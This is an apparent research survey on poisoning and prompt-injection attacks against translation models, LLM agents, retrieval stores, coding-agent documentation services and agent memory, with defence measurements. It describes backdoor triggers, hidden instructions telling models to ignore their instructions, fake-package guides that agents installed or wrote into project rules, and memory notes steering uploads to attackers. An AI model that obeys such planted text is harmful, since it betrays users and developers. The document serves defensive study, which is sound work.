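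The 20% figure is less alarming than it looks because software that identifies languages can catch much of the doctored text behind it. The figure comes from a method that puts doctored Indonesian-English pairs into the Malay-Javanese file, so the model learns the mistranslation directly from misfiled text. When the researchers discarded the fifth of the data that scored lowest on a language-identification check, they removed about half of these pairs. Two other methods, which altered real Malay-Javanese pairs, succeeded in 13 to 14% of tests. The check passed 76% of the pairs from one method and nearly 100% from the other.

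Numbers were hard to corrupt across languages. In a further test with 4,096 planted pairs, attempts to replace one number with another, such as 13 with 73, succeeded in 3% of Indonesian-English translations. Attempts to turn a number like 4 into 4,000 succeeded in 0.3%. Numbers look the same in languages that share a script, so the model has seen many correct examples. These low rates are reassuring for a shop worried about refund amounts, but changing numbers like 4 into 4,000 worked 58% of the time within Malay-Javanese itself.

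Script also limits which translations the poisoned data affects. Poisoned Tamil-Javanese data affected about 62% of test translations from Tamil into English and Indonesian, but none from English into Indonesian. The triggers were in Tamil script, which none of the other languages uses. Poisoned data in Azerbaijani, which is related to Turkish and shares its script, might therefore affect a shop with Turkish customers, though the study included neither language.

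### Backdoors in LLM-based translators

An LLM learns from general web text, then from examples of following instructions, and sometimes from translations. No published experiment appears to have poisoned an LLM used as a translator and counted its mistranslations. The closest studies use tasks other than translation to test whether a backdoor planted in one language also works in others.

In *TuBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in either French or Chinese, altering one in five so that a trigger sentence made the model refuse a reasonable request. When they translated the trigger into each of 12 languages, the model refused more than 99% of the time on average. They also made BLOOM, an older open model, insert a brand name into its answers, which is closer to a mistranslation than a refusal is. After they poisoned its Spanish and Indonesian data, the attack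 succeeded more than 95% of the time in English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese. It carried over poorly to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, which were missing from BLOOM's original training data.

Other models are much less affected. Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, trained three models to label harmless sentences as toxic when they contained the letters "cf". They report average success rates of 71.6% for Gemma 7B, 18.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 13.5% for Aya 8B. Excluding tests in the poisoned language, the rates fall to about 66%, 11% and 1%, so the backdoor rarely worked in other languages in Aya.

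Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, repeated the brand-name attack on three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. The backdoor did not spread to another language in any of the 24 combinations they tested. They suggest that small models connect their languages too weakly for it to spread. This may be right, but half of the combinations used poisoned English data, and in one model that attack succeeded at most 1% of the time even in English, so there was almost no backdoor to spread.

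More capable models seem to be more exposed, because a model that learns well also learns false examples well. In tests by He and colleagues, transfer was near-perfect in GPT-4o and weaker in GPT-3.5. Of the three designs that Xu and colleagues compared in the older experiments, the best translator was also the easiest to poison.

An attacker could reach an LLM's training data through the comment sections of websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of web pages. In simulations on stored copies of these pages, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. The chance for a page picked at random is therefore

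0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. To get 250 into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which some 6,300 would have comments. Automated posting makes that feasible. But the filters in this test kept only English text, and the study did not involve translation.

Later training again weakened the effect of the poisoning. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, then trained the models on clean instruction-following examples. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the larger ones less than 15%. An attacker might therefore do better to poison the translations that a developer uses for fine-tuning, which are fewer and come later. Nobody knows whether 32 false pairs could affect an LLM as they did the 2019 system.

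### Changing the output directly

*Hacking Neural Networks* (Kissner, 2019) described a simpler attack well before LLMs took over translation. In its example, a company with a small budget buys translation software so its help desk can offer support in every language. When a customer loses a password, an employee writes in German that the customer should visit the login page and click "Reset Password". An attacker has tampered with the translation model, so the English reply names the attacker's website instead of the login page. The employee sees only the correct German text, and the customer has no reason to doubt a reply from the real help desk.

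The scenario is invented, but later experiments make it more plausible. Xu and colleagues planted a web address after the names of organisations such as Google and CNN, using 32 false pairs for each name, and found the attack generally effective. Kissner's attacker has access to the model file and can continue its training, so he doesn't need to wait for a crawler. Kissner points out that companies sometimes store these files separately from their code and forget to protect them equally well. He recommends treating a model file like a database of passwords.

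Someone who runs the translation service, or has stolen an administrator's account, can use a few lines of ordinary code to replace a phrase in the output, without retraining the model. The code can act on a single customer's messages for an hour and then stop, so tests before and after would find nothing wrong. A poisoned model is harder to hide because it responds to the trigger phrase no matter who enters it, so a tester could set it off by chance.

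An attacker could also edit a translation memory, a store of earlier translations that many companies reuse when the same sentence comes up again. If someone changes the stored English for a common Turkish complaint, the software will use the altered version whenever a customer sends that complaint. This works even if the translation model is sound, because the software doesn't run the model on that sentence.

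A malicious browser extension is more limited because it can't alter text that the shop's server receives directly from the translation company. But it can change a translation on an employee's screen, and the employee may then paste the false text into the agent.

### From a wrong word to a wrong action

The attacks in these studies planted insults, reversed meanings, brand names and a web address. An attack counted as successful when the planted text appeared or the model misbehaved in the intended way. None planted an instruction for a second model to follow, so an attacker who wants the shop's agent to pay a refund would need several further steps.

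To carry an instruction, the planted text would have to be longer, probably a full sentence. The translation studies mostly added or changed a single word, and even the "long" insult that Wang and colleagues tried on Einstein was only three words, "disgraced German academic". The extra length may not be a great obstacle, because in one heavily poisoned system Wang and colleagues saw signs that the model completed the planted phrase from memory once it had begun, though they did not test whole sentences.

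The attacker would also need a trigger that occurs in the shop's messages. They can choose a rare, harmless Turkish phrase and later send it to the shop as a customer. A common phrase would be harder to poison because the training data contains many correct translations of it. Nobody who reads the Turkish message would find an instruction in it, which is the main advantage over writing the instruction in Turkish. However, the attacker has to know which translator the shop uses and wait for the translator's developer to collect the poisoned text and train on it. The backdoor must then survive any later training.

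For each message that contains the trigger, the chance of a fraudulent refund is

P(translator produces the instruction) × P(agent follows it) × P(software permits the refund)

where each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. Suppose the first is 53%, as with 2,048 false pairs in the large 2019 system. If the agent followed one in ten such instructions and the software permitted half of the resulting refunds, the attack would work about 2.7% of the time. Only the 53% comes from an experiment, and that experiment added one word. None of these studies connected a poisoned translator to an agent, so none of them measured the whole chain.

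The attacker could also plant a false statement instead of an instruction. If the translator turned "my parcel arrived" into "my parcel never arrived", an agent working properly might offer a refund. The second probability would then probably be much higher, since the agent would have nothing suspicious to resist. This change is also similar to one achieved in the experiments, where "help refugees" became "stop refugees". A dishonest operator who edits the English directly can insert either the instruction or the false statement with certainty, and the result then depends entirely on the agent and the software that approves refunds.

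## What a change of language does to injected instructions and filters

Even an honest translator replaces every word of a hidden instruction. The shop's agent then reads English wording that the attacker never chose, which may make its model more or less likely to obey. A filter may also detect the instruction more easily in one language than in the other. Many tests of injection don't measure these effects because they use only English. *INFUSE* (October 2026), a set of 56 hand-written attacks on agents, lists its English-only testing among its limitations.

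### Whether a translated instruction keeps its force

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a brief test of translated attacks, which Google DeepMind ran while testing defences for its Gemini models. The researchers took English attack texts that made an undefended Gemini 2.0 send a user's passport number to the attacker, and translated them into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. An automated method called TAP had written the English texts, revising them based on Gemini's responses. Translation lowered the success rate of 74% of the texts, especially those that had worked best. Some weak texts worked better after translation, most of all in Chinese.

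Any rewording would probably produce part of this pattern. TAP had tuned the wording to Gemini, so a change was likely to weaken the best texts, while the weakest could hardly get worse. In another of the team's experiments, a program randomly dropped vowels and changed capitals in one weak attack text and kept the best version it found in 100 steps, which raised the success rate on fresh examples from 4% to 32%. An attacker could use translation the same way, trying several languages and keeping whichever works. *AutoPI* (2026) describes a program that searches for attacks this way. In one travel scenario where a fixed set of attack texts had failed, the program succeeded with an instruction written entirely in French.

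Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, compared languages on a larger scale. They asked Llama 3, an open model, to review 484 papers accepted by ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They then hid a sentence in white text on each paper's first page, telling the model to ignore its instructions, reject the paper and give it a low score. They wrote the hidden sentence in English, Japanese, Chinese or Arabic and left the rest of the paper in English.

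| Language of the hidden sentence | Average change in score (out of 10) | Papers with a harsher decision | Papers that fell from acceptance to strong rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.2% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.0% | 42.4% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 88.0% | 22.1% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 19.8% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of all 484 papers, including those the model had not originally accepted. With the Japanese and Chinese instructions, about as many papers lost their acceptance as with the English one, but fewer dropped to a strong rejection. The Arabic instruction changed 37% of decisions, but only about half of those became harsher, so the model seems to have reacted to the unfamiliar text without following it.

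Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 follows instructions less reliably in Arabic. Poor translation could also explain the Arabic result, since a machine translated the sentence and the study used only one version in each language. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) examines jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules, and attributes low success rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu mainly to bad translations. Human testers got harmful responses 76% of the time on average, compared with 60% for automatically translated prompts. The Arabic result is therefore poor evidence that a service for Arabic speakers is safe from an attacker who writes good Arabic.

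The effect of language also depends on the model. In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) tested seven open models with hostile instructions in English and Bangla. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 31% of the time in English and 26% in Bangla, but three of the seven models were more vulnerable in Bangla. BanglaLLaMA, a model adapted to Bangla, was more vulnerable in English, obeying 41% of the English attacks and 26% of the Bangla ones.

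In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated an existing security test into eleven languages and ran it on an agent that used GPT-5-mini. Attacks succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% of the time on average in the other languages. It is unclear whether the attacks were translated too. Hofman and colleagues write in one place that they preserved the hostile prompts exactly, and in another that direct translations of English jailbreak prompts were enough to cause harm. If they translated only the user's request, the result would mean an agent is easier to divert when its real task is in a language other than English.

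### Which instruction a model puts first

Developers train models to rank instructions by source, with the system's instructions above the user's and both above anything in a tool result. In July 2026, Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether language disturbs this ranking. They gave 13 models pairs of contradictory instructions in every combination of English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese. They measured compliance with the higher-ranking instruction as

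score with the conflicting instruction ÷ score without it

so that 100% means that the lower-ranking instruction had no effect.

The tests that set a user's instruction against a tool result come closest to indirect prompt injection. Average compliance was 55.7% when the two were in the same language and 62.0% when their languages differed. With the user's instruction in English, compliance was 54.6% against an English tool result, 58.3% against a Chinese one and 64.8% against a Hindi one. Moon and colleagues suggest that a change of language helps the model keep the two instructions apart, though they did not test this explanation directly.

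If they are right, the shop's translator removes a useful clue by putting the hidden Turkish instruction into English, the language of the developer's prompt. English was also the hardest language to override in most of the models that Moon and colleagues examined closely. They did not test Turkish, and the effect may be small in the best models. Averaged over all kinds of conflict, compliance was only 3 points higher when the languages differed, and GPT-5 scored above 95% in every language.

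An attacker who knows which model an agent uses could exploit that model's strongest language. Chinese instructions had an unusually strong influence on Qwen3-30B, a Chinese model, as did German, Spanish and French instructions on Mistral-Small, which comes from a French company. In another part of the study, models had to withhold the words "Access Granted" from anyone without the right code, and instructions in Chinese were the hardest to override on average. English is therefore not always the attacker's best choice.

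Hofman and colleagues also tried translating everything into English before the agent read it. The attack success rate outside English fell from 47.3% to 40.4%, closing a little less than half of the gap. This appears to conflict with the idea that translation helps the attacker, but the two studies may measure different things. Clear English makes the attack more persuasive, but it could also make the agent better at its real task when the user's request is translated too. A shop that translates the customer's whole message gets both effects, and nobody has measured which is larger.

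### Guards when the user writes in another language

A guard model is a separate model that judges whether a text or a proposed action is safe. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, October 2026) introduces LinguaGuardBench, which tests whether a guard's verdict depends on the language of the user's request. It uses 1,220 steps (868 safe and 352 unsafe) from recorded runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading hostile text. The researchers translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They left the hostile text unchanged, so the test does not show whether a guard recognises a translated attack.

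Some guards change their verdicts even when a request differs only by an added space. Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured this noise for each guard and subtracted it from the share of verdicts that changed after translation. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average remaining change was 1.5 percentage points in French, 2.1 in German, 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. The four built specifically to judge agents' actions did worse than the five general-purpose models, averaging 6.2 points in Amharic against 3.0. Rewording the request in English had less effect than translating it, and changed no general-purpose guard's verdicts by more than 1.4 points.

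A changed verdict can be a missed attack or a false alarm. Nemotron Nano 9B caught only 54% of the unsafe steps with English requests, and 4.3 percentage points fewer with Turkish ones. The larger Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked 4.1 points more of the safe steps with Turkish requests. ShieldAgent changed 12% of its verdicts in Swahili, the most of any guard, but this mostly helped because it blocked fewer safe steps than the 44% it had blocked in English.

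The changes were also concentrated in a few requests. When the researchers translated a request for a highly rated hotel in Paris into Turkish, a guard called TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of the agent's steps to blocking 92%. An average change of 3 points could therefore mean that most Turkish customers notice nothing while a few can't get anything done. The 1,220 steps came from only 58 different requests, so the averages are less certain than they would be with 1,220 independent steps.

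Frontier guards' scores changed by about one point at most. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did not change its verdict in any of 3,660 comparisons when the researchers deleted the user's request. It evidently judged the steps from the rest of the record, which often repeats what the user wanted. The language of the request therefore doesn't affect it, but the test can't show how it would behave when the request matters. The shop's guard, for example, may need to know whether the customer asked for a refund or only for a delivery date.

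### Filters that read translated attacks

Other researchers have translated the attack texts. In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) tested two widely available filters on hostile and harmless texts in English, Kurdish and Arabic.

| Language of the texts | ProtectAI's filter: attacks flagged | ProtectAI's filter: harmless texts flagged | Meta's filter: attacks flagged | Meta's filter: harmless texts flagged |
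|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.6% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kurdish | 97.6% | 97.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Arabic | 74.4% | 75.0% | 1.2% | 0% |

ProtectAI's filter flagged the largest share of attacks in Kurdish, but in both Kurdish and Arabic it flagged harmless texts as often as attacks, so its verdicts didn't help tell them apart. Meta's filter missed almost all attacks in all three languages, so translation can't be the main reason it fails.

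A filter trained on two languages does better, although the evidence comes from artificial data. Muhtadi and Tazwar trained a detector on English and Bangla by combining a small language model with counts of short character sequences. They tested it on texts generated from templates, with attack categories absent from its training data. It caught 89% of the attacks, and 95% of its alarms were correct, which gives a combined score (F1) of 0.92. A high F1 score was easy to reach because most of the test texts were attacks. Another model in the same test flagged every text and still scored 0.83.

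The published figures imply that the detector flagged about 11% of harmless texts. If one message in a thousand contained an attack, a shop would get more than a hundred false alarms for every attack caught. Muhtadi and Tazwar limited the harm from false alarms by adding a warning to the model's instructions instead of blocking the text. Average attack success fell from 31% to 21% in English and from 26% to 20% in Bangla. The gap between the languages was wider in Qwen3.5-9B, where attack success fell from 41% to 11% in English but only from 45% to 33% in Bangla. The Bangla attacks were machine-translated, so the detector may partly have learned to spot translated text.

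Detectors that read a model's internal activations seem to depend less on language. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a classifier trained on the activations of Qwen3-8B during English AgentDojo tasks. Given one example exposed to an injection and one clean example, the classifier ranked them correctly 97.5% of the time in English and 94.0% of the time in a Chinese version of the tasks, which included translated tool content. This method requires access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models.

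Language can also affect a defence that doesn't try to recognise attacks. In Google DeepMind's version of spotlighting, software inserts a special marker after every eighth character of untrusted text and warns the model not to follow instructions there. Shi and colleagues found that the markers work mainly by breaking words into unfamiliar pieces. They expect the method to work poorly in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word, but did not test this.

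### A filter before the translator, after it, or both

The shop could filter the customer's Turkish message, the English translation, or both. The table shows the best result each option could achieve if the filters worked well.

| What happens | Filter on the Turkish | Filter on the English |
|---|---|---|
| The translator faithfully passes on a hidden instruction | Can catch it | Can catch it |
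| The translator obeys a hidden instruction and writes a false statement | Can catch the instruction | Finds only an ordinary sentence |
| A compromised translator adds an instruction | Finds only an innocent message | Can catch it |
| The customer lies about the parcel | Nothing to catch | Nothing to catch |

A filter on the Turkish original protects the translator as well as the agent, but it has to work in every language that customers use. If it treated Turkish as ProtectAI's filter treated Kurdish, it would block almost every customer's messages. The shop would have to test it on harmless Turkish messages as well as attacks.

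A filter on the translation needs to work only in English, the language that most filter developers train and test on. This is cheaper for a shop with customers in twenty languages. But if the translator obeys a hidden instruction, as many LLM-based ones sometimes do, the instruction may be gone by the time the filter runs. Translated attacks may also read differently from the English ones in the filter's training data. Demirkiran and Ernstberger list translating text before filtering it as an untested idea. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) describes a filter of this kind and reports detection rates above 96% in five languages, but for jailbreaks typed by users. It also reports a perfect F1 score, which may mean that the test was too easy.

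Using both filters covers the first three cases. Suppose the Turkish filter catches 50% of faithfully translated instructions and the English one 80%. If their mistakes were independent, together they would catch

1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.90

or 90%. These are illustrative figures, and independence is unlikely, because an instruction phrased as a polite note could escape both. If the English filter already caught everything that the Turkish one did, adding the second filter would gain nothing in this case and the total would remain 80%. False alarms add up as well. If the filters wrongly flagged 5% and 2% of harmless messages, together they would flag up to 7%.

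The second filter is still worth having for the cases that only one of the two filters can catch. It matters most if the shop uses an LLM as its translator or has little control over the company that runs the service. Even with both filters, the shop should compare the Turkish with the English, and it needs the delivery record to detect a lie about the parcel.

### Rewriting text to clean it

Since a change of wording can weaken an attack, a developer might rewrite untrusted text on purpose. The developer could have another model paraphrase it or use round-trip translation, which translates the text into one or more other languages and then back. *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) proposed round-trip translation to expose harmful requests hidden behind elaborate wording, so that a model would more easily refuse them.

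Earlier work had shown that an attacker can adapt to translation. *Lost In Translation* (2023) reports that round-trip translation made six existing attacks that rely on altered wording 66% less effective on average. When the study included machine translation in the search for attack texts, it found some that survived the round trip. *AdvBDGen* (2024) reports that well-designed backdoor triggers also survived in tests with Google's translator through French, Russian and Spanish.

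Shi and colleagues tested paraphrasing on Gemini with three automated methods of writing attacks. The table gives the success rate of each method's best attack text.

| Model and defence | Actor Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no defence | 98.2% | 99.4% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, paraphrasing | 0% | 0.8% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.0, paraphrasing | 53.0% | 17.6% | 77.4% |
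| Gemini 2.0, paraphrasing, with attacks tuned against it | 31.2% | 4.8% | 95.2% |

Paraphrasing almost eliminated two of the three attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It worked less well on Gemini 2.0, where the same attack methods had success rates of 97 to 100% without a defence. The tasks differed slightly, with emails for one model and calendar entries for the other, so it is uncertain how much less effective paraphrasing was on Gemini 2.0.

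A paraphrase rarely reproduces the strings of odd-looking tokens that Beam Search adds to an instruction, but a good one keeps the meaning of the ordinary sentences that TAP writes. When TAP could test its texts on the defended system, it found one that worked 95.2% of the time after about 1,000 queries. Tuning made the other two methods less successful, which Shi and colleagues think may be because the defence gives them confusing feedback. This does little to protect the system, because an attacker can choose TAP.

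Paraphrasing also causes a delay, because the paraphrase has to be finished before the main model starts. A filter can run while the main model is writing, and the software can discard the answer if the filter raises an alarm. Round-trip translation takes at least two steps, one after the other. The shop already waits for one translation, so adding a round trip would mean three.

Paraphrasing can also lose information. It did not reduce the quality of Gemini's email summaries, but Shi and colleagues warn that their test emails may not have been complicated enough to reveal a problem. A rewritten complaint might lose an order number or turn "two of the three items" into "the items", and the agent would refund the wrong amount.

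The rewriting model can itself be misled. It reads the attacker's text before anything has cleaned it, and if it is an LLM, it may follow an instruction in that text, such as one to leave a sentence unchanged, just as an LLM-based translator can. Shi and colleagues point out that a paraphraser may also refuse to rewrite text it recognises as hostile. This keeps the attack from the main model, but a paraphraser that is too strict would also turn away legitimate messages. Shi and colleagues did not report how many of TAP's successful texts had misled the paraphraser and how many had survived an accurate paraphrase.

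For round-trip translation, a developer could avoid this risk by using an older model built only to translate. But that model would preserve the meaning of a plainly worded request for a refund, so the agent's model would still have to resist the request.

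## Poisoned knowledge bases, documentation and agent memory

A hostile message from a customer enters the context of one conversation, but a document in the shop's knowledge base can enter the context whenever anyone asks a related question. An attacker who gets one document into the knowledge base therefore doesn't need to contact the shop again. Public documentation that coding agents look up carries the same risk, as do the notes that some assistants keep about their users.

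### How retrieval ranks passages

Most knowledge bases for LLMs use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a store for passages related to a question and gives them to the model with the question. Software first splits each document into passages. A neural network called an embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software turns each question into a vector as well, compares it with the stored vectors and adds the *k* closest passages to the context.

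A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, t) = (q · t) ÷ (|q| × |t|)

The software computes q · t by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. |q| is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose a customer asks for a refund for a late parcel. The question's vector is (2, 2, 1), which has length 3, and the software retrieves two passages.

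| Passage | Vector | Length | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's forum post: late parcels get a refund without a return | (7, 6, 6) | 11 | 32 ÷ 33 = 0.97 |
| Shop's page on late parcels | (3, 6, 2) | 7 | 20 ÷ 21 = 0.95 |
| Shop's rule that every refund requires a return | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 19 ÷ 21 = 0.90 |
| Shop's page on gift wrapping | (1, 4, 8) | 9 | 18 ÷ 27 = 0.67 |

For the forum post, the top of the fraction is 2 × 7 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 6 = 32. Before the attacker wrote the post, the model's context would have contained the page on late parcels and the rule about returns. Now the post ranks first and the rule drops out. The attacker did not have to delete or change the rule, and nothing in the context contradicts the post.

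### What a planted entry has to do

A planted entry has to meet two conditions. The software must retrieve it, and it must then change what the model writes. The chance of success is therefore

P(software retrieves the entry) × P(entry changes the output once retrieved)

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) built the first attack of this kind on RAG systems around these two conditions. The conditions can conflict, because an entry that only repeats the customer's question would rank very high but would not tell the model what to answer. For each entry, Zou and colleagues therefore first wrote a passage that made a model give the attacker's answer when it read nothing else, then added text that made the whole entry more similar to the question.

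In the main test, the attacker could not read the store or query the embedding model or the LLM. The store held 2,681,468 genuine texts, and the attacker added five entries for each target question. The LLM gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions, while five earlier methods stayed below 70%. The genuine texts offered little protection because a planted entry competes only with the few that are close to the question.

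These tests used older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Five entries per question also give the attacker a large advantage, because if the software retrieves five passages, all five may be the attacker's. Later researchers have tried to succeed with one entry, which is closer to what an attacker could do with a single forum post.

### False facts and planted instructions

A poisoned entry can contain a false statement, such as a made-up refund policy, or an instruction that tells the model what to answer. Which works better depends on the model. *DenialRAG* (2026) compared several attacks that each used one planted document. A direct instruction succeeded 84 to 92% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5-mini, and 91 to 99% on GPT-5.2. On GPT-5.5, the most effective entry on all three question sets presented its false claim as an update. GPT-5.5 may be better at ignoring instructions in documents,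 but this would not help it judge whether a policy has changed.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) ran 15 attack scenarios on each of five models. The attack succeeded in 7 scenarios on GPT-5.3, 9 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 on Llama 4. Claude's answer broke safety rules in only one scenario, compared with 14 for Llama 4, because Claude usually mentioned the planted content without giving usable harmful instructions. Fifteen scenarios are too few to rank GPT-5.3 and Claude, but Llama 4 is probably more vulnerable to the attack than either.

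False facts are harder to filter out than planted instructions. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes earlier work in which a checking agent reliably blocked planted instructions but had trouble with small edits to genuine text, such as replacing one name with another. An attacker who can edit the shop's returns page could change "14 days" to "140 days". The page would contain no instruction and would rank about as high as before, so the attacker would meet the retrieval condition without extra work.

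Attackers can poison code examples in a similar way. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) plants examples that do the job a developer asks for and use the expected function names, but contain a security weakness. Some also carry comments that describe the code as secure. An agent that copies such an example produces a working program, so ordinary tests may not reveal the weakness.

### Documentation that coding agents fetch

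Before using a library, a package of ready-made code, coding agents often look up its documentation. Several services collect this documentation and deliver it to agents through MCP. Coding agents can usually install software and run commands, so a planted instruction can do more damage through them than through a customer service desk.

Context7, run by Upstash, is one of the largest of these services. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that it has around 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million downloads. Context7 let library maintainers add instructions to help AI assistants use their documentation. The security firm Noma found that the service passed these instructions to agents without changing or filtering them.

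*CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes how an attacker could use this feature to make an agent send the attacker passwords and keys from a developer's files and then delete files. The developer would only have to make a routine request for documentation. The entry covers versions up to 2.1.2. VulnCheck, the firm that supplied the entry, rated the flaw medium, at 6.4 out of 10. VulnCheck's detailed scores list no harm to Context7 itself but high harm to connected systems. The entry does not report that anyone exploited the flaw.

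Shmueli (2026) reports in *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* that Upstash released a fix on 23 February 2026, six months before the entry appeared. In March, Shmueli tested a similar service called Context Hub, where volunteers contribute documentation. He wrote two false guides, one for the payment service Stripe and one for Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. Each guide contained instructions to install a package that did not exist and to add a rule requiring that package in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the coding agent Claude Code reads. Shmueli ran each of three Claude models 80 times.

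| Model | Added the fake package to the project | Added the false rule to CLAUDE.md | Warned the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 | 71 | 0 |
| Sonnet | 35 | 46 | 38 |
| Opus | 0 | 15 | 39 |

In some runs Sonnet warned about the package but added it anyway. Opus never added the package, but in 15 runs with the Stripe guide it wrote the rule into the project's instructions file. That file is part of the shared project, so other developers' agents will read the rule later without seeing the false guide. *SOK* calls this kind of spread from agent to agent a "Viral Agent Loop".

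Shmueli develops a competing product. In his test, he made the attack easier by telling the agent to follow the set-up steps in the documentation. He served the guides from his own computer, so the test does not show that Context Hub's maintainers would have accepted them. However, he found that they accepted changes to documentation within hours, while three proposed security fixes went unreviewed.

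Other projects also check documentation less strictly than code, and many accept changes to it automatically. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes an attacker who edits only a project's set-up instructions so that they name a misspelled package, an outdated version or an unfamiliar download server. The project itself contains no malicious code. A developer might notice the odd name before installing the package, but an agent may install it at once.

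### How far one edit reaches

Many people can write to these stores. Anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of its documents. An attacker can also publish a website for a search engine to index, and an employee can alter a company's private files. Shannon explains in *Quality and Safety in Context7* that anyone can submit a repository or a website to Context7. If the shop's software indexes old support conversations, any customer can write to its knowledge base by sending a complaint.

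An attacker may need to poison only a small fraction of a knowledge base. *ImportSnare* (2025) tested planted manuals that recommended a fake version of matplotlib, a popular charting library. With DeepSeek-V3, the attack began to work better once the planted manuals exceeded 3% of the documents that mentioned matplotlib, or 0.01% of the whole knowledge base.

One edit can then affect many people. Suppose 2,000 customers a month ask the shop about late parcels, the software retrieves the planted post for half of them, and the post changes the answer in a fifth of those cases. The shop would give

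2,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 200

wrong answers a month. These figures are invented, but the multiplication explains why an attacker might accept a low success rate per question. In a documentation service, the same edit could reach developers at thousands of companies.

### False memories that act in later sessions

Some assistants keep a memory, a set of short notes about the user that carries over between conversations. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied how an attacker can plant a false note without access to the memory. They call this attack sleeper memory poisoning.

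A user gives the assistant a document to read, such as a web page or a report. The document contains text that looks like a request from the user to save a note, for example that the user wants all exported files uploaded to a certain address. If the assistant saves the note, the attacker needs nothing more from that conversation. Weeks later, when the document is no longer in the context, the user asks for help with an export. The software retrieves the note, and the assistant uploads the files to the attacker's address.

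The researchers used one LLM to write attack texts, tested them on another model, and had the first LLM criticise the failures. They then chose a single template that worked with any false memory. Their tests used 700 documents, including news articles, court cases, emails and code. Of these, 500 carried a false preference, belief or personal detail, and 200 carried a note meant to change an agent's actions. In some assistants the model saves notes itself with a memory tool, while in others a separate program processes the conversation and selects what to keep. The table shows how often the false memory was saved.

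| Model | False preference or belief, saved by the model | False preference or belief, saved by a separate program | Note about actions, saved by the model | Note about actions, saved by a separate program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
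| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

Claude resisted the attacks best and often refused openly, whereas the other models tended to ignore failed attacks without comment. The software around the model also matters. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when it used the instructions and memory tools of Claude or Gemini.

In a smaller test on GPT-5.4, an explicit request to save the fact worked 97.5% of the time, while a casual hint worked 8.3% of the time. The document therefore has to contain a fairly obvious instruction, which a filter might catch. But the saved note is an ordinary statement about the user, so a filter that checks the memory later will find no instruction.

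A saved false memory does harm only if the software later retrieves it, which happened at least 90% of the time when a request was on a related topic. Attackers can make retrieval more likely by wording the memory like the requests they expect from the user, which increases its cosine similarity to them. Once retrieved, false memories about actions changed what the agent did in 60% of related tasks with Claude and 89% with Gemini. The full attack, from document to changed behaviour, succeeded in 41 to 74% of related conversations and 3 to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. Its success rate for unrelated requests never exceeded 5%.

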